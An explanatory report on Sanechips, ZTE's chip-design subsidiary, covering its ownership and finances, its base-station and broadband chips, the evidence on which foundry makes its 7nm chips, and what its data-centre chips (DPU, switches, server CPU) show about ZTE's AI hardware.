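# Sanechips, ZTE's chip design subsidiary, and its AI chip efforts

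## Sanechips and the chips it designs for ZTE

Sanechips is a Chinese company that designs chips for its owner, the Shenzhen telecoms equipment maker ZTE. Most of its chips go into ZTE's own mobile base stations, routers and broadband equipment. ZTE has extended its chip work from communications to cars and data centres, including processors for AI. In Chinese, Sanechips still trades as ZTE Microelectronics (中兴微电子), and its full legal name in English is Shenzhen ZTE Microelectronics Technology.

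### A chip company without a factory

Sanechips is a fabless company, meaning that it designs, develops and sells chips but pays specialist contractors to manufacture them. Contractors also package and test the chips. ZTE (中兴通讯) describes this arrangement in *发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金报告书（草案）（修订稿）摘要* (2021), its summary of a share deal.

Chip design starts with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast it must run, how much power it can use and what it should cost. Engineers divide the work among processor cores, memory and fixed circuits, then describe those circuits in a specialised programming language. They simulate this description extensively because they can't patch a mistake in silicon as they could in software. Design software then lays out the chip, placing the transistors and routing the wires between them.

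The finished layout goes to a foundry, a company such as TSMC, Samsung or SMIC that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The foundry turns the layout into a set of masks, which work much like photographic negatives, and uses them to build the circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. A packaging firm cuts the wafer into chips and puts each one in a casing with electrical contacts. After testing, the chip goes onto a circuit board, where it runs ZTE's software.

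Foundries offer several generations of manufacturing technology, called process nodes and named in nanometres (7nm, 5nm). A smaller number means a newer generation with denser transistors, though the number no longer measures any particular part of the chip. Engineers lay out a design to suit one foundry's rules for one node, so switching foundries means redoing much of the layout and testing it again.

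Relying on outside manufacturers makes a fabless company cheap to run, but its production is easy to interrupt. In the 2021 summary, ZTE warned investors, without naming any manufacturer, that few worldwide could meet Sanechips' technical requirements, and that a capacity shortage or a strained relationship with one of them could delay deliveries.

### Ownership and money

ZTE dates its chip research to 1996 in its report for the first half of 2026, *二〇二六年半年度报告*. Sanechips was established as a separate company on 28 November 2003, according to *Introduction of a Strategic Investor by a Subsidiary*, ZTE's stock-exchange announcement from November 2015. At the time, ZTE held 90% of the company and an investment partnership called Sai Jia Xun held the other 10%.

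The investor was China's national chip fund, whose largest shareholder was the Ministry of Finance. The fund valued the company at RMB 7.6 billion and agreed to put in RMB 2.4 billion of new money for 24%, which cut ZTE's stake to 68.4%. ZTE promised to place enough extra orders to cover the gap if the company's 2017 revenue fell short of RMB 6.48 billion. The fund could also force an exit if the company failed to make agreed progress towards a stock-market listing.

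The English name was in use by mid-2017. Flaherty (2017) described Sanechips Technology as the renamed ZTE Microelectronics in *ZTE subsidiary Sanechips uses CEVA core for low power cellular chip*.

No listing followed. On 10 September 2020 the fund agreed to sell its entire 24% stake to Renxing Technology, a ZTE subsidiary, for RMB 3.315 billion, about 38% more than it had paid. According to ZTE's reply to the Shenzhen stock exchange, two investment vehicles, Hengjian Xinxin and Huitong Rongxin, together supplied RMB 2.6 billion of that and received 18.8219% of Sanechips in return that October. ZTE then bought back their stake with new ZTE shares worth RMB 2.61 billion, which valued all of Sanechips at RMB 13.87 billion. The transfer was completed on 27 October 2021, according to 中信建投证券's *关于中兴通讯股份有限公司发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金实施情况之2021年度持续督导工作报告书* (2022), a follow-up report by the securities firm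 that advised on the deal. ZTE and its subsidiaries have owned all of Sanechips since then.

Sanechips' revenue grew in jumps. It rose tenfold, from RMB 293 million in 2013 to RMB 3.06 billion in 2014, and ZTE did not explain the rise when it published the figures. Net profit fell from 44% of revenue to 15% over the same year, which suggests that the kind of business changed as well as its size. Revenue jumped again in 2020, by more than 80% to RMB 9.23 billion, while Chinese operators were building 5G networks at scale.

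The most recent figures in the deal documents are for 2021, when Sanechips had revenue of RMB 9.73 billion and net profit of RMB 840 million. Revenue was below the valuers' forecast of RMB 10.23 billion, while profit was above their forecast of RMB 757 million. 中信建投证券 commented only on the profit. ZTE said Sanechips had more than 2,000 research and development staff in mid-2020. These figures are several years old and a poor guide to the company's present size.

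Very little of Sanechips' revenue came from outside ZTE. In November 2020, the Shenzhen exchange asked whether Sanechips depended heavily on its parent, and quoted the relevant percentages, which appear in the valuation firm 沃克森's reply, *关于深圳证券交易所《关于对中兴通讯股份有限公司的重组问询函》之核查意见* (2020). The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Period | Revenue (RMB billion) | Share sold to ZTE | Sold outside ZTE (RMB billion) |
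|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.18 | 88.82% | 0.58 |
| 2019 | 5.00 | 88.35% | 0.58 |
| January–June 2020 | 6.03 | 95.10% | 0.30 |

Sales to customers other than ZTE were therefore flat, at roughly RMB 0.6 billion a year. ZTE's share of sales rose in 2020 because ZTE was buying far more. Sanechips' revenue and profit are also weak evidence of how it would fare in an open market, since they depend on how much ZTE orders and what price the two companies agree on.

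### One phone's signal through a base station

Suppose someone uploads a photograph from a phone. The radio signal reaches an active antenna unit, which ZTE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) defines as the main equipment at a 5G base station for receiving and transmitting radio signals. Inside the unit, an amplifier strengthens the faint signal and a converter turns it into a stream of numbers.

A digital intermediate-frequency chip then shifts the wanted channel down to a lower frequency, filters out neighbouring channels and discards unneeded samples. The remaining data travels, usually over a fibre, to a baseband chip. This chip estimates how walls and reflections have distorted the signal, separates phones transmitting at the same time, turns the waveform back into bits and uses error-correcting codes to repair any flipped by noise. The photograph is now ordinary data and can be sent to the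 operator's network.

A programmable chip could do all this. The usual candidate is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. However, much of an FPGA consists of the switches and spare wiring that make this possible. A custom chip has only the circuits the job needs, so it can do the same arithmetic with less power and in a smaller area.

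The saving grows with the number of antennas. ZTE sells antenna units with 64 transmitting and receiving channels. If each channel carries a 100 MHz signal at a common 5G sampling rate of 122.88 million samples a second, with 32 bits to a sample, the unit has to handle about 250 gigabits of raw data every second. At that rate, small savings on each operation add up. Less heat also allows a smaller and lighter unit, which matters at the top of a mast.

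Some of the energy is saved outside the chip, in the power amplifier that the base station uses to transmit to the phone. The amplifier is most efficient near full output, but it also distorts the signal most there. The intermediate-frequency chip can apply the opposite distortion beforehand so that the two largely cancel, which lets the amplifier run efficiently without spoiling the transmission.

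The drawback of a custom chip is its upfront cost. Design work and masks cost about the same for a thousand chips as for a million, so a custom chip makes financial sense only for a company that ships a lot of equipment, as ZTE does. An error or a change in the standard can also force a new version of the chip, whereas a programmable chip might need only an update.

It is harder to say how much of this ZTE has achieved. In 2021 ZTE reported that Sanechips' 7nm "core chips" for 5G were in commercial use across its wireless range, and said that its own chips for wired equipment had low power consumption. It did not say which of the 5G chips did baseband work and which did intermediate-frequency work, and it gave no figure in watts, unit cost or comparison with a rival's chip. The engineering case for custom chips is generally good, but any estimate of ZTE's savings has to rely on the company's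 own statements.

### Routers, fibre and cars

After the base station, the photograph passes through routers. A router reads the address on each packet of data and chooses which line to send it on. Doing this at hundreds of gigabits a second requires dedicated chips. In 2020 ZTE said it wanted its next chips for carrier networks to have more capacity and bandwidth, to cause less delay, and to be programmable, so that engineers could add new network protocols without replacing the chip. Its 2026 report describes high-end routers with ports of 400 and 800 gigabits a second, and a function built into the chip that keeps delay within set limits for chosen traffic.

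Home broadband needs a different kind of chip. In a passive optical network (PON), one fibre from the operator's building splits among many homes through parts that need no electricity. Because the homes share the fibre, the operator's equipment has to assign each one times to send and lock on to each short burst of light as it arrives. ZTE says it is shipping an optical-access processor that supports 50G PON, which runs at up to 50 gigabits a second. Sales may still be modest, because the same report describes 50G PON in China as being in trials in housing estates, factories and business parks.

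Long-distance links use coherent optics, which carry data in the phase and polarisation of light as well as its strength. Over hundreds of kilometres of fibre, the pulses spread and their polarisation rotates. A coherent digital signal processor at the receiving end reverses these distortions, then corrects the remaining errors. ZTE lists an 800G (800 gigabits per second) version among the chips it has shipped. It also cites the research firm Omdia as ranking it first in the world for shipments of one class of 800G optical port for eight consecutive quarters. That ranking counts ports, and ZTE does not say how many of them contain its own processor.

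Car chips are Sanechips' newest move beyond telecoms. ZTE names two families of system-on-chip, a single chip that holds a complete system. The A series (览岳) combines the dashboard displays, driving functions and vehicle control, and the M series (撼域) is for a car's central computer. An S series handles radio links between a car and its surroundings. ZTE says the range is in commercial use or has been selected for models at brands including FAW, SAIC and GAC, but it does not say which chip has reached which stage. A carmaker may select a chip well before any car containing it goes on sale.

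ZTE credits all these products to the group as a whole. Linking them to Sanechips is a fairly safe inference, because in 2021 ZTE described Sanechips as the business through which it designs and develops chips.

### What "self-developed" and the patent counts mean

ZTE regularly calls its chips self-developed (自研), but such chips can include finished circuit blocks licensed from other firms. Chip designers routinely license these blocks, much as software companies build on other people's libraries, and one of Sanechips' own products clearly includes them.

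The RoseFinch7100 was a chip for narrowband IoT, a slow, low-power type of mobile connection for devices such as meters that must run for years on a battery. Sanechips announced it in 2017 for release that September. It was built around the CEVA-X1, a processor design licensed from CEVA. According to Flaherty, the CEVA core handled both the radio processing and the general control of the device, so the chip needed no separate microcontroller. Sanechips had therefore licensed the part that did most of the computing. Its own contribution would have been choosing the core, integrating it with the rest of the chip, and getting the chip to draw two microamps in sleep mode.

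None of this is unusual or improper, but the label "self-developed" does not indicate how much of a chip Sanechips could still design if a licensor withdrew. That may vary by product.

ZTE counted about 6,100 chip patent applications by 30 June 2026, up from just over 4,100 in mid-2020, and more than 3,700 grants. These figures cover the whole ZTE group. Sanechips and its subsidiary held far fewer patents in their own names: 742 registered in mainland China in September 2020, by ZTE's count.

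The growth in patents is a sign of steady research, and a large portfolio helps a company negotiate licences with rivals, but it does not measure how well the chips perform. Patent examiners check whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious, and never have to test a working chip. Companies also patent ideas they never build, and may file the same invention in several countries, and each filing can add to the total. A chip's speed and power consumption depend on the quality of the whole design and on the process node a foundry can offer.

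## Who manufactures the chips: company statements and press reports

TSMC probably made Sanechips' 7nm base-station chips, at least until early 2022. The evidence comes from press reports citing unnamed sources, since ZTE has publicly mentioned "global partners" without naming them. It is unclear who makes Sanechips' most advanced chips today, or on which process node.

### The 7nm chips and the 5nm plan

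ZTE's 7nm claim dates to July 2019, when its president, Xu Ziyang, said it had designed a 7nm chip for 5G and that the chip was in mass production, according to 阿思达克's *中兴(00763.HK)完成联通(00762.HK)5GSA内场测试7nm芯片量产*, a Hong Kong news item that relayed mainland media. ZTE was also developing a 5nm chip.

In early June 2020 another ZTE executive, Tu Jiashun, said that the baseband chip and the digital intermediate-frequency chip both used a 7nm process, according to *7nm量产商用背后 中兴这2年的“拓荒”华为掩盖不住*, an article on the Chinese electronics trade site HQEW. These chips handle the two main stages of digital processing in a base station.

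Xu said at ZTE's shareholder meeting on 19 June 2020 that the 5nm chips would launch in 2021, according to CnTechPost's *ZTE president says 5nm chips will be available in 2021* (2020). But CnTechPost also reported that on 11 October, ZTE vice president Li Hui said the 5nm chip was still experimental and the 7nm chip was in commercial use as the main control chip in base stations and switches. A 2021 launch was still possible then, but it would have left little time to fix a faulty design.

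It is unclear what happened to the 5nm plan after that. In December 2020 ZTE told the Shenzhen stock exchange that it wanted its next wireless chips to have more computing power, memory and interfaces, but did not give a node. In April 2021 it put the total cost of its research project on key 5G chips at RMB 6.48 billion, and the only node it mentioned was 7nm. In February 2022 unnamed sources said ZTE was still considering nodes beyond 7nm, according to Nikkei Asia's *China's ZTE boosts chip capabilities amid Huawei's crackdown woes* (2022). If they were right, ZTE probably missed its 2021 date. It may have launched a 5nm chip later, or dropped the plan. Its 2025 annual report and 2026 half-year report don't settle this, because ZTE names no node in the chip passages of either.

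### How a design claim became a factory claim

On 17 June 2020 an investor used the Shenzhen exchange's question-and-answer site to ask ZTE about its progress on 5nm. ZTE replied that it could design and develop chips, that its 7nm chips were in volume production and in commercial use in 5G networks worldwide, and that its 5nm chips were at the 技术导入 ("technology introduction") stage. ZTE's Hong Kong shares rose about 22% the next day, according to CnTechPost's *ZTE shares surge 22% as its 5nm chip makes progress*.

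Some of the coverage implied that ZTE could manufacture these chips itself. The Chinese web portals Sina and Sohu ran reports that could be read this way, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese telecoms giant ZTE clarifies that it only designs chips*. CnTechPost (2020) blamed commentators on the social networks WeChat and Weibo, who said ZTE had production capabilities like TSMC's. The English-language site Gizmochina (2020) reported that ZTE had begun "importing 5nm process technology", and later added a correction.

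The confusion is understandable because designers and foundries use "mass production" differently. A fabless company means that a foundry is making its design in large numbers, while a foundry means that it can make chips at that node in volume for any customer. ZTE was using the phrase in the fabless company's sense and was not claiming to manufacture the chips itself.

Translating "technology introduction" as "importing" was similarly misleading, because it suggested that ZTE was bringing the manufacturing technology itself into China. For a chip designer, the term means adapting circuits to a foundry's new node and usually ordering some test chips. The manufacturing equipment stays at the foundry.

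Xu had told the shareholder meeting on Friday 19 June that ZTE did the front-end and back-end design (describing the circuits and laying them out) and relied on partners for production. ZTE published a formal correction on WeChat the next day, stating that it designed communication chips and could not manufacture them. Its shares were down 5.36% on Monday morning.

ZTE's correction, in CnTechPost's translation, dismissed as "misinterpretations" the reports that its 7nm chips were in mass production and its 5nm chips were being introduced, although ZTE had told the investor much the same three days earlier. Global Times' *ZTE focuses on chip design, does not have manufacturing capabilities* (2020) reported that ZTE denied 7nm mass production had begun, then quoted Xu as saying that it had. ZTE was most likely denying that it owned a factory, since Li repeated the 7nm claim in October. ZTE's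 Hong Kong shares rose 5.6% the day after Li spoke, according to *ZTE’s Stock Jumps as Firm’s 7-nm Chip Comes to Market* (Li and Zhang, 2020), even though the claim was by then 15 months old.

### The reports naming TSMC

By June 2020, Taiwanese media had reported that TSMC made the 7nm base-station chip and that another company packaged it, according to CnTechPost. The English version calls this company "Moonlight Casting Control", which looks like a literal translation of 日月光投控, the Chinese name of the Taiwanese packaging firm ASE Technology Holding. The packaging was 2.5D, in which several chips sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon whose fine wiring connects them.

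Sources told Nikkei Asia in 2022 that ZTE used TSMC's 7nm process and advanced packaging for its 5G base-station processors. The article doesn't quote ZTE or TSMC on this. The Taiwanese account names a different packaging firm, although ZTE could have used both firms for different chips or at different times.

Other outlets soon repeated the story. *ZTE using TSMC’s 7-nm process to build custom chips*, a blog post from the engineering society IEEE ComSoc, summarises the Nikkei article and gives the more advanced node as 5nm, a detail Nikkei's sources had not specified. Reports that repeat Nikkei's story add no independent evidence that TSMC made the chips.

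The timing supports the TSMC account. In 2019 only TSMC and Samsung were making 7nm chips for outside customers, while SMIC was just starting volume production at 14nm. If ZTE's 7nm chip was in production that July, as Xu said, SMIC can't have made it. Samsung could have, but the press reports point to TSMC.

One of Nikkei's sources described the volume as still small, and ZTE has described mass production; both can be accurate. China had about 1.3 million 5G base stations from all suppliers by 2021, whereas a popular phone can sell tens of millions of units in a year. Even a large base-station business may therefore be a fairly small customer for a foundry.

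Sanechips' gross margin fell from about 33% in 2019 to an expected 26% or so in 2020. In a March 2021 reply prepared for ZTE, the valuation firm 沃克森 attributed the drop to higher supplier prices. Chinese operators had sped up their 5G construction in the first half of 2020, so Sanechips placed rush orders with foundries and other suppliers and paid considerably more. Prices came down once ordering returned to normal in the second half.

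### Chiplets and 3D stacking

In its 2026 half-year report, ZTE claims breakthroughs in connecting chiplets and in 3D-stacked packaging, but does not say which of its chips use either technique. Both can improve chips made on older manufacturing processes, but designers also use them with the newest processes, so the claim is not evidence that Sanechips has had to use older ones.

Chiplets are small dies (pieces of silicon) that together do the job of one large chip. Engineers design and test them separately, then a packaging firm joins them in a single package. The main saving is in yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall on a wafer at random, a simple estimate is

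yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit area).

If a design needs 600 mm² of silicon and the wafer has 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, about 30% of single 600 mm² dies will work. Each working die therefore uses about 2,000 mm² of wafer. If the design is split into four 150 mm² chiplets instead, about 74% of them will work. If the links between chiplets add 10% to the area and each chiplet has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, a working product uses about 960 mm² of wafer, roughly half as much as the single die.

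This saving depends on testing the chiplets before assembly. With four untested chiplets, the chance that all of them work is again about 30%, and one bad chiplet can ruin the whole package. The saving is larger when defects are more common, so chiplets are particularly useful at a foundry that still has high defect rates on a node. A designer can also reserve the scarce advanced wafers for the circuits that benefit most and make the rest on an older node.

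Power efficiency is harder to recover because packaging does not make transistors more efficient. A newer node can make a large difference: according to the South China Morning Post, Huawei's 7nm Kirin 980 phone chip was 40% more power-efficient than its predecessor, though design changes probably account for part of that. Engineers can compensate by using more silicon and running it more slowly at a lower voltage, but this costs more per product. Moving data between chiplets also takes more energy than moving it within one die. At an illustrative half a picojoule per bit, a link carrying one terabyte a second uses 4 watts.

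3D stacking places dies on top of one another, which shortens the path between a processor and its memory and saves energy and time. However, heat from the lower die has to escape through or around the one above it. That could be a serious constraint in an antenna unit, which is a sealed box on a mast, often with no fan.

Advanced packaging also needs specialist factories. Among Chinese firms, SJ Semiconductor offers a viable alternative to TSMC's packaging, but its peak capacity is about a tenth of TSMC's, according to sources in Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*. An executive told Nikkei that packaging was easier than advanced chip manufacturing. Sanechips may therefore find advanced packaging easier to get in China than a 5nm process, although makers of AI chips want the same packaging lines.

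### Possible suppliers in 2025 and 2026

| Foundry | Evidence of Sanechips orders | Fit with its advanced designs |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 7nm base-station chips, according to unnamed sources (Nikkei Asia) | Has 7nm, 5nm and newer nodes, but US rules restrict some Chinese orders |
| SMIC | A 55nm chip, announced jointly in 2017 (CnTechPost) | Can make 7nm chips, but capacity is scarce |
| Samsung | None known | Has 7nm, 5nm and newer nodes, but US rules restrict some Chinese orders |

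The best-documented order is for the RoseFinch7100, the narrowband IoT chip. Sanechips and SMIC announced its commercial launch together. The 55nm process suited a cheap, low-power chip but was several generations behind 7nm, so this order is weak evidence of who makes the base-station chips.

TSMC's position has changed since the Nikkei report. In December 2024, DIGITIMES referred to a halt in TSMC's supply of 7nm chips in a headline about job cuts at a Chinese server-chip designer. It is not publicly known whether the halt affected Sanechips. DIGITIMES also reported that month that Samsung was concentrating on older processes as it sought more foundry business in China.

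SMIC is the obvious alternative for 7nm, but it would have to allocate capacity to Sanechips. China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). Huawei, ZTE's main domestic rival, plays a key role in the expansion, according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, and Huawei needs wafers for its own AI chips. But base-station chips need relatively few wafers, so a small share of SMIC's capacity could meet much of Sanechips' demand for them.

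ZTE's half-year report contains a hint that some production may be moving to China. In its passage on fixed-line access, ZTE says it is speeding up the 国产化 (domestic sourcing) of core optical components, chips and modules. The term can refer to a Chinese design, a Chinese factory or both, and ZTE does not link it to any foundry.

Stockpiling also makes it harder to tell who manufactures the chips, because a chip in a newly sold base station may be much older than the base station. ZTE's inventories grew by RMB 11.67 billion in the first nine months of 2020, and the company told the Shenzhen exchange that it was building up stock to keep its supply chain stable. The figure covers the whole group and all kinds of goods, so it doesn't measure how many chips ZTE held.

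### Records that could identify the foundry

A teardown would be the most direct evidence of who made a chip. Analysts open the package, photograph the markings on the die and examine a cross-section under an electron microscope. They can identify the process node, and often the foundry, from the dimensions and layout of the transistors, because each foundry builds them slightly differently. Markings on the package may also show when it was assembled.

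Two analysis firms have taken apart some of ZTE's hardware and sell their findings to clients. Yole SystemPlus' *ZTE 5G AAU Chipset* covers the manufacturing process and supply chain of selected chips in a 5G antenna unit. TechInsights' *Sanechips ZX297100 NB-IoT Chipset Basic Floorplan Analysis* covers a chip for low-power connected devices. The Yole study is more relevant to the 7nm question, but a teardown of an early 5G unit could not identify the manufacturer of a chip made in 2026.

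TechInsights found that the 5nm processor in a Huawei laptop was made by TSMC in 2020, about three years before the teardown, according to TechHQ's *A teardown of the latest laptop shows a chip made in Taiwan*. The teardown identified the manufacturer, but the chip was evidence of an old order and did not show that Huawei could still buy from TSMC.

Customs records could show who shipped chips to ZTE, when and from where, but they would be weaker evidence of who made them. A chip may go from the foundry to a packaging firm in another country before it reaches ZTE, and the customs description may be as general as "integrated circuits". A supplier list in a company filing could confirm payments to a foundry, but not which chips they were for, because the same foundry might be making both 55nm and 7nm chips. To show who makes Sanechips' advanced chips now, an analyst would need to take apart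 a recent base station and find a chip with a recent production date.

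## AI chips: what filings and product specifications show

Sanechips designs several chips for AI data centres, but ZTE's recent reports and product brochure do not name an AI accelerator among them. These chips carry data between accelerators or run the servers that hold them. The accelerators in ZTE's AI servers, such as GPUs, come mainly from other companies.

"AI chip" can mean three things. An accelerator does most of the neural-network arithmetic in a data centre. A neural processing unit (NPU) does similar arithmetic, usually on a smaller scale, and is often one block of a chip that has other functions. A data-movement chip carries data to and from the accelerators and does little of this arithmetic itself. ZTE sells products containing each type, so it is easy to credit Sanechips with more than ZTE has claimed.

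| Product | Kind of chip | Published figure | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinghai (定海) | Data movement (DPU) | 400 gigabits a second | Sanechips |
| Tianyi (天屹) | Data movement (switch between servers) | 12.8 terabits a second | Sanechips |
| Lingyun (凌云) | Data movement (switch between accelerators) | 51.2 terabits a second | Sanechips |
| Zhufeng (珠峰) | Server CPU, outside all three groups | 128 cores | Sanechips, on Arm's architecture |
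| Card in an optical-access unit | NPU | Over 100 TOPS | Not stated |
| Business gateway | Probably an NPU | 133 "T" | Not stated |
| Home screen | Probably an NPU | 4 TOPS | Not stated |
| GPUs in ZTE's AI servers | Accelerator | Varies | Nvidia, Biren, Kunlunxin and others |

### Why moving data limits inference

Inference means running a trained model to get answers. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip running a typical model has to read all the model's parameters from memory. With 14 billion parameters at one byte each, the chip reads 14 gigabytes per token.

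A hypothetical accelerator can do 100 trillion operations a second (100 TOPS), and its memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second. The model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so the arithmetic circuits could produce about 3,600 tokens a second, but the memory can supply only enough data for about seven.

Serving many users at once helps, because one reading of the parameters can produce a token for each of them, but each user also needs a KV cache. This cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, so the model doesn't have to recalculate them. If a model has 48 layers and each stores 2 × 8 × 128 two-byte numbers per token, the cache grows by about 0.2 megabytes per token. A 100,000-token conversation then takes about 20 gigabytes. Operators can move idle caches to cheaper storage, but must fetch them quickly when the user returns.

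Large models create a different kind of traffic because engineers often split each layer across several accelerators, which have to combine their partial results before starting the next layer. An 80-layer model with two exchanges per layer needs 160 exchanges for every token. These add 1.6 milliseconds per token if each exchange takes 10 microseconds, or 8 milliseconds if each takes 50, and faster arithmetic doesn't shorten that delay.

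### Dinghai: getting data into the server

Dinghai is a data processing unit (DPU), a chip that takes over networking, storage and security work from a server's main processor. ZTE rates it at 400 gigabits a second in *筑基互联网*, its 2025 brochure for internet companies, and says it uses processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions.

When data arrives from another machine, a DPU processes the packets' network headers, decrypts or decompresses the contents if necessary, and writes them directly into the memory where the server needs them. This direct transfer, called remote direct memory access (RDMA), spares the main processor from copying the data. Dinghai handles packets and has circuits for encryption and compression, according to Huatai Securities' *稀缺全栈算力布局，自研芯片即将展翼* (2025), a Chinese broker's report on ZTE.

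This could speed up inference, for example by letting an accelerator fetch a stored KV cache instead of rebuilding it. At 400 gigabits a second, the 20-gigabyte cache above would arrive in about 0.4 seconds at best. Rebuilding it would take at least 2.8 quadrillion operations, or 14 seconds on an accelerator that sustains 200 trillion a second.

ZTE (2026) said in a June press release that its DPU hardware gives GPUs direct access to stored caches, and that the system finds the data it needs in the cache more than 70% of the time. ZTE did not name the DPU, though Dinghai is the likely candidate. It also did not describe the workload, and the hit rate depends heavily on how often users return to the same text.

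Huatai cites one case in which a storage server using Nvidia's BlueField DPU delivered 64 gigabytes a second instead of 40 and used 500 watts instead of 1,200. This case is good evidence that DPUs can be useful, but Dinghai may perform quite differently.

### Tianyi and Lingyun: connecting the accelerators

A switch chip forwards data to the right port. If too much data is heading for one port, the chip briefly stores some of it and can signal the senders to slow down. AI data centres have two networks that need switch chips.

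The "scale-up" network links accelerators so they can share the work on each layer of a model, which requires very high bandwidth and very short delays. The "scale-out" network joins many servers into a cluster, usually over Ethernet or a rival standard, InfiniBand.

Tianyi is an Ethernet chip for the scale-out network. ZTE's brochure lists its capacity as 12.8 terabits a second, enough for 32 ports at 400 gigabits a second.

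Lingyun is for the scale-up network. According to Huatai, ZTE presented it at a computing conference in Datong in August 2025 as the basis for linking Chinese GPUs, with a capacity of 51.2 terabits a second. That would be enough for 64 ports at 800 gigabits a second. ZTE's brochure includes an unnamed "high-speed interconnect chip" for use inside a machine, and the passages on chips in its 2025 annual report and 2026 half-year report mention switch chips but not Lingyun. The name and capacity therefore come from Huatai, which recommended ZTE's shares and disclosed that it and its affiliates held a stake of at least 1%.

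ZTE's switches are a poor guide to what Sanechips can design, because large switches contain many chips and some models use other companies' chips. ZTE's half-year report lists complete switches with capacities from 12.8 to 460.8 terabits a second, and the brochure includes designs based on Marvell, Cisco and Nvidia silicon. The brochure labels the 32-port, 400-gigabit switch as ZTE's own innovation, but not the 128-port version, which has a capacity of 51.2 terabits a second. A ZTE switch that matches Lingyun's headline figure may not contain any large Sanechips switch chip.

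Capacity figures can also differ by a factor of two. Huatai gives 25.6 terabits a second for the 32-port box, apparently because it counts traffic in both directions.

### Zhufeng: the host processor

Zhufeng is a server CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system and ordinary software. ZTE says it has 128 cores that run at 3 GHz and can briefly reach 3.8 GHz. Huatai puts the base speed at 3.1 GHz and says the chip uses version 9 of the architecture that Arm licenses to chip designers.

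ZTE also reports a score of 582 on SPEC CPU 2017's integer rate test, which it calls the best among Chinese Arm-based chips. The test measures how much general computing work a processor completes when all its cores are busy, not AI performance. ZTE's Zhufeng servers hold two processors, and the brochure does not specify whether the score is for one or both.

One of these servers, the R6910 G3, is an AI product that combines two Sanechips Zhufeng CPUs with eight GPUs. The GPUs are the accelerators and do most of the arithmetic, while the CPUs load the data and schedule the work.

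Neither ZTE nor Huatai gives a process node for Zhufeng, Dinghai, Tianyi or Lingyun, although Huatai names TSMC's 7nm process for one of ZTE's baseband chips. ZTE says it has shipped Dinghai, switch chips and a "domain-specific processor" (probably Zhufeng) to operators, internet companies or other customers, but doesn't say how many. The brochure's total of about 200 million chips a year covers everything Sanechips makes, from home broadband chips to server processors.

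### What the TOPS figures mean

ZTE has also put AI processing into equipment for telecoms operators, offices and homes. The largest of these products is an optical line terminal, the device at the operator's end of a fibre broadband network. ZTE says the terminal has a card that combines a CPU and an NPU, delivers over 100 TOPS and can run language models such as Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B.

The business gateway, which ZTE developed with China Telecom, connects an office to the internet and runs a DeepSeek model on site. In its 2025 annual report, ZTE said the gateway had "133T built-in computing". The home screen, a smart display for voice control and household services, has 4 TOPS of computing power. ZTE had shipped more than 3 million of its smart screens by the end of June 2026, though that total may include earlier versions.

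ZTE does not say in these reports who designed the NPU in any of the three products. It calls the home screen "self-developed" but, as with ZTE's chips, a product with that label may still contain another company's technology. The chips that ZTE says it has shipped include one for smart gateways, so Sanechips may have designed the business gateway's main chip, but another company could still have designed the part that runs the model. The optical terminal's card could hold a separate accelerator, possibly designed by Sanechips, rather than an NPU block. A teardown of each product could probably show who designed these parts.

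ZTE also leaves out the number format, which makes the TOPS figure hard to interpret because chips can usually do more operations a second when each number has fewer bits. For example, Jiemian's *From chips to systems* (2026) reports that the version of Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD shown in Shanghai in July 2026 had a claimed 1 exaFLOPS (a billion billion operations a second) with 8-bit numbers and 2 exaFLOPS with 4-bit numbers. If the gateway's 133 TOPS is a 4-bit figure, its 8-bit performance might be only about 67 TOPS.

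Even with the format, a buyer could not tell from the figure how quickly the product answers. Memory bandwidth can limit a 100-TOPS processor to a few tokens a second, as in the earlier example, and ZTE gives no bandwidth for any of these products. ZTE says the optical terminal's card supports DeepSeek-R1 but does not specify which version. The full R1 model has 671 billion parameters, which would take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so the card probably runs one of the much smaller versions.

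### OEX and other companies' GPUs

ZTE's most ambitious AI machine is the OEX supernode. A supernode links many accelerators so closely that they can work as one machine. Almost every major computing vendor at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 exhibited one, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

OEX stands for Orthogonal Electrical eXchange. In an orthogonal design, the computing boards and the switch boards sit at right angles and plug directly into each other where they cross. This removes the cables between them, shortens the electrical path and leaves fewer parts to fail. One cabinet holds up to 128 GPUs. The cabinet ZTE was offering in 2025 held 64, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. ZTE says customers can expand an OEX system to about 16,000 GPUs. It describes this as scale-out in its Chinese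 report, so the figure is for a cluster, not a single supernode.

The GPUs come from outside ZTE. Jiemian reports that ZTE developed the machine with Chinese GPU suppliers, and ZTE says customers can replace the GPUs, CPUs and switch chips. An OEX cabinet could therefore use another company's switch chips, and ZTE does not say whether the system it exhibited contained Lingyun. The count of 128 GPUs is a poor measure of performance unless ZTE names the GPU model.

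The brochure lists 14 companies whose GPUs work in ZTE's servers, including Nvidia, Intel, Biren, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads and MetaX, but not Sanechips. Huatai wrote in October 2025 that ZTE's servers mainly used other companies' GPUs and CPUs.

ZTE's 2026 half-year report says the company leads China's operator market in the "CUDA-like ecosystem" for AI computing (智算类 CUDA 生态). CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. ZTE's claim is probably about servers that use Chinese chips with similar software, rather than Nvidia's chips. China Mobile used the same term, 类CUDA, in a 2025 tender for inference servers, for lots in which the main chips came from the Chinese designer Kunlunxin, according to Huatai. ZTE won the largest share of those lots, 17%, worth RMB 885 million.

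### Is there a Sanechips accelerator?

ZTE's documents suggest that it has no accelerator on general sale. A company selling one would normally publish the product's name, memory capacity and bandwidth, and release software for running models on it. ZTE provides this kind of detail for Zhufeng, and at least a name and speed for Dinghai and Tianyi. Huatai's table of Sanechips' main products lists no accelerator either.

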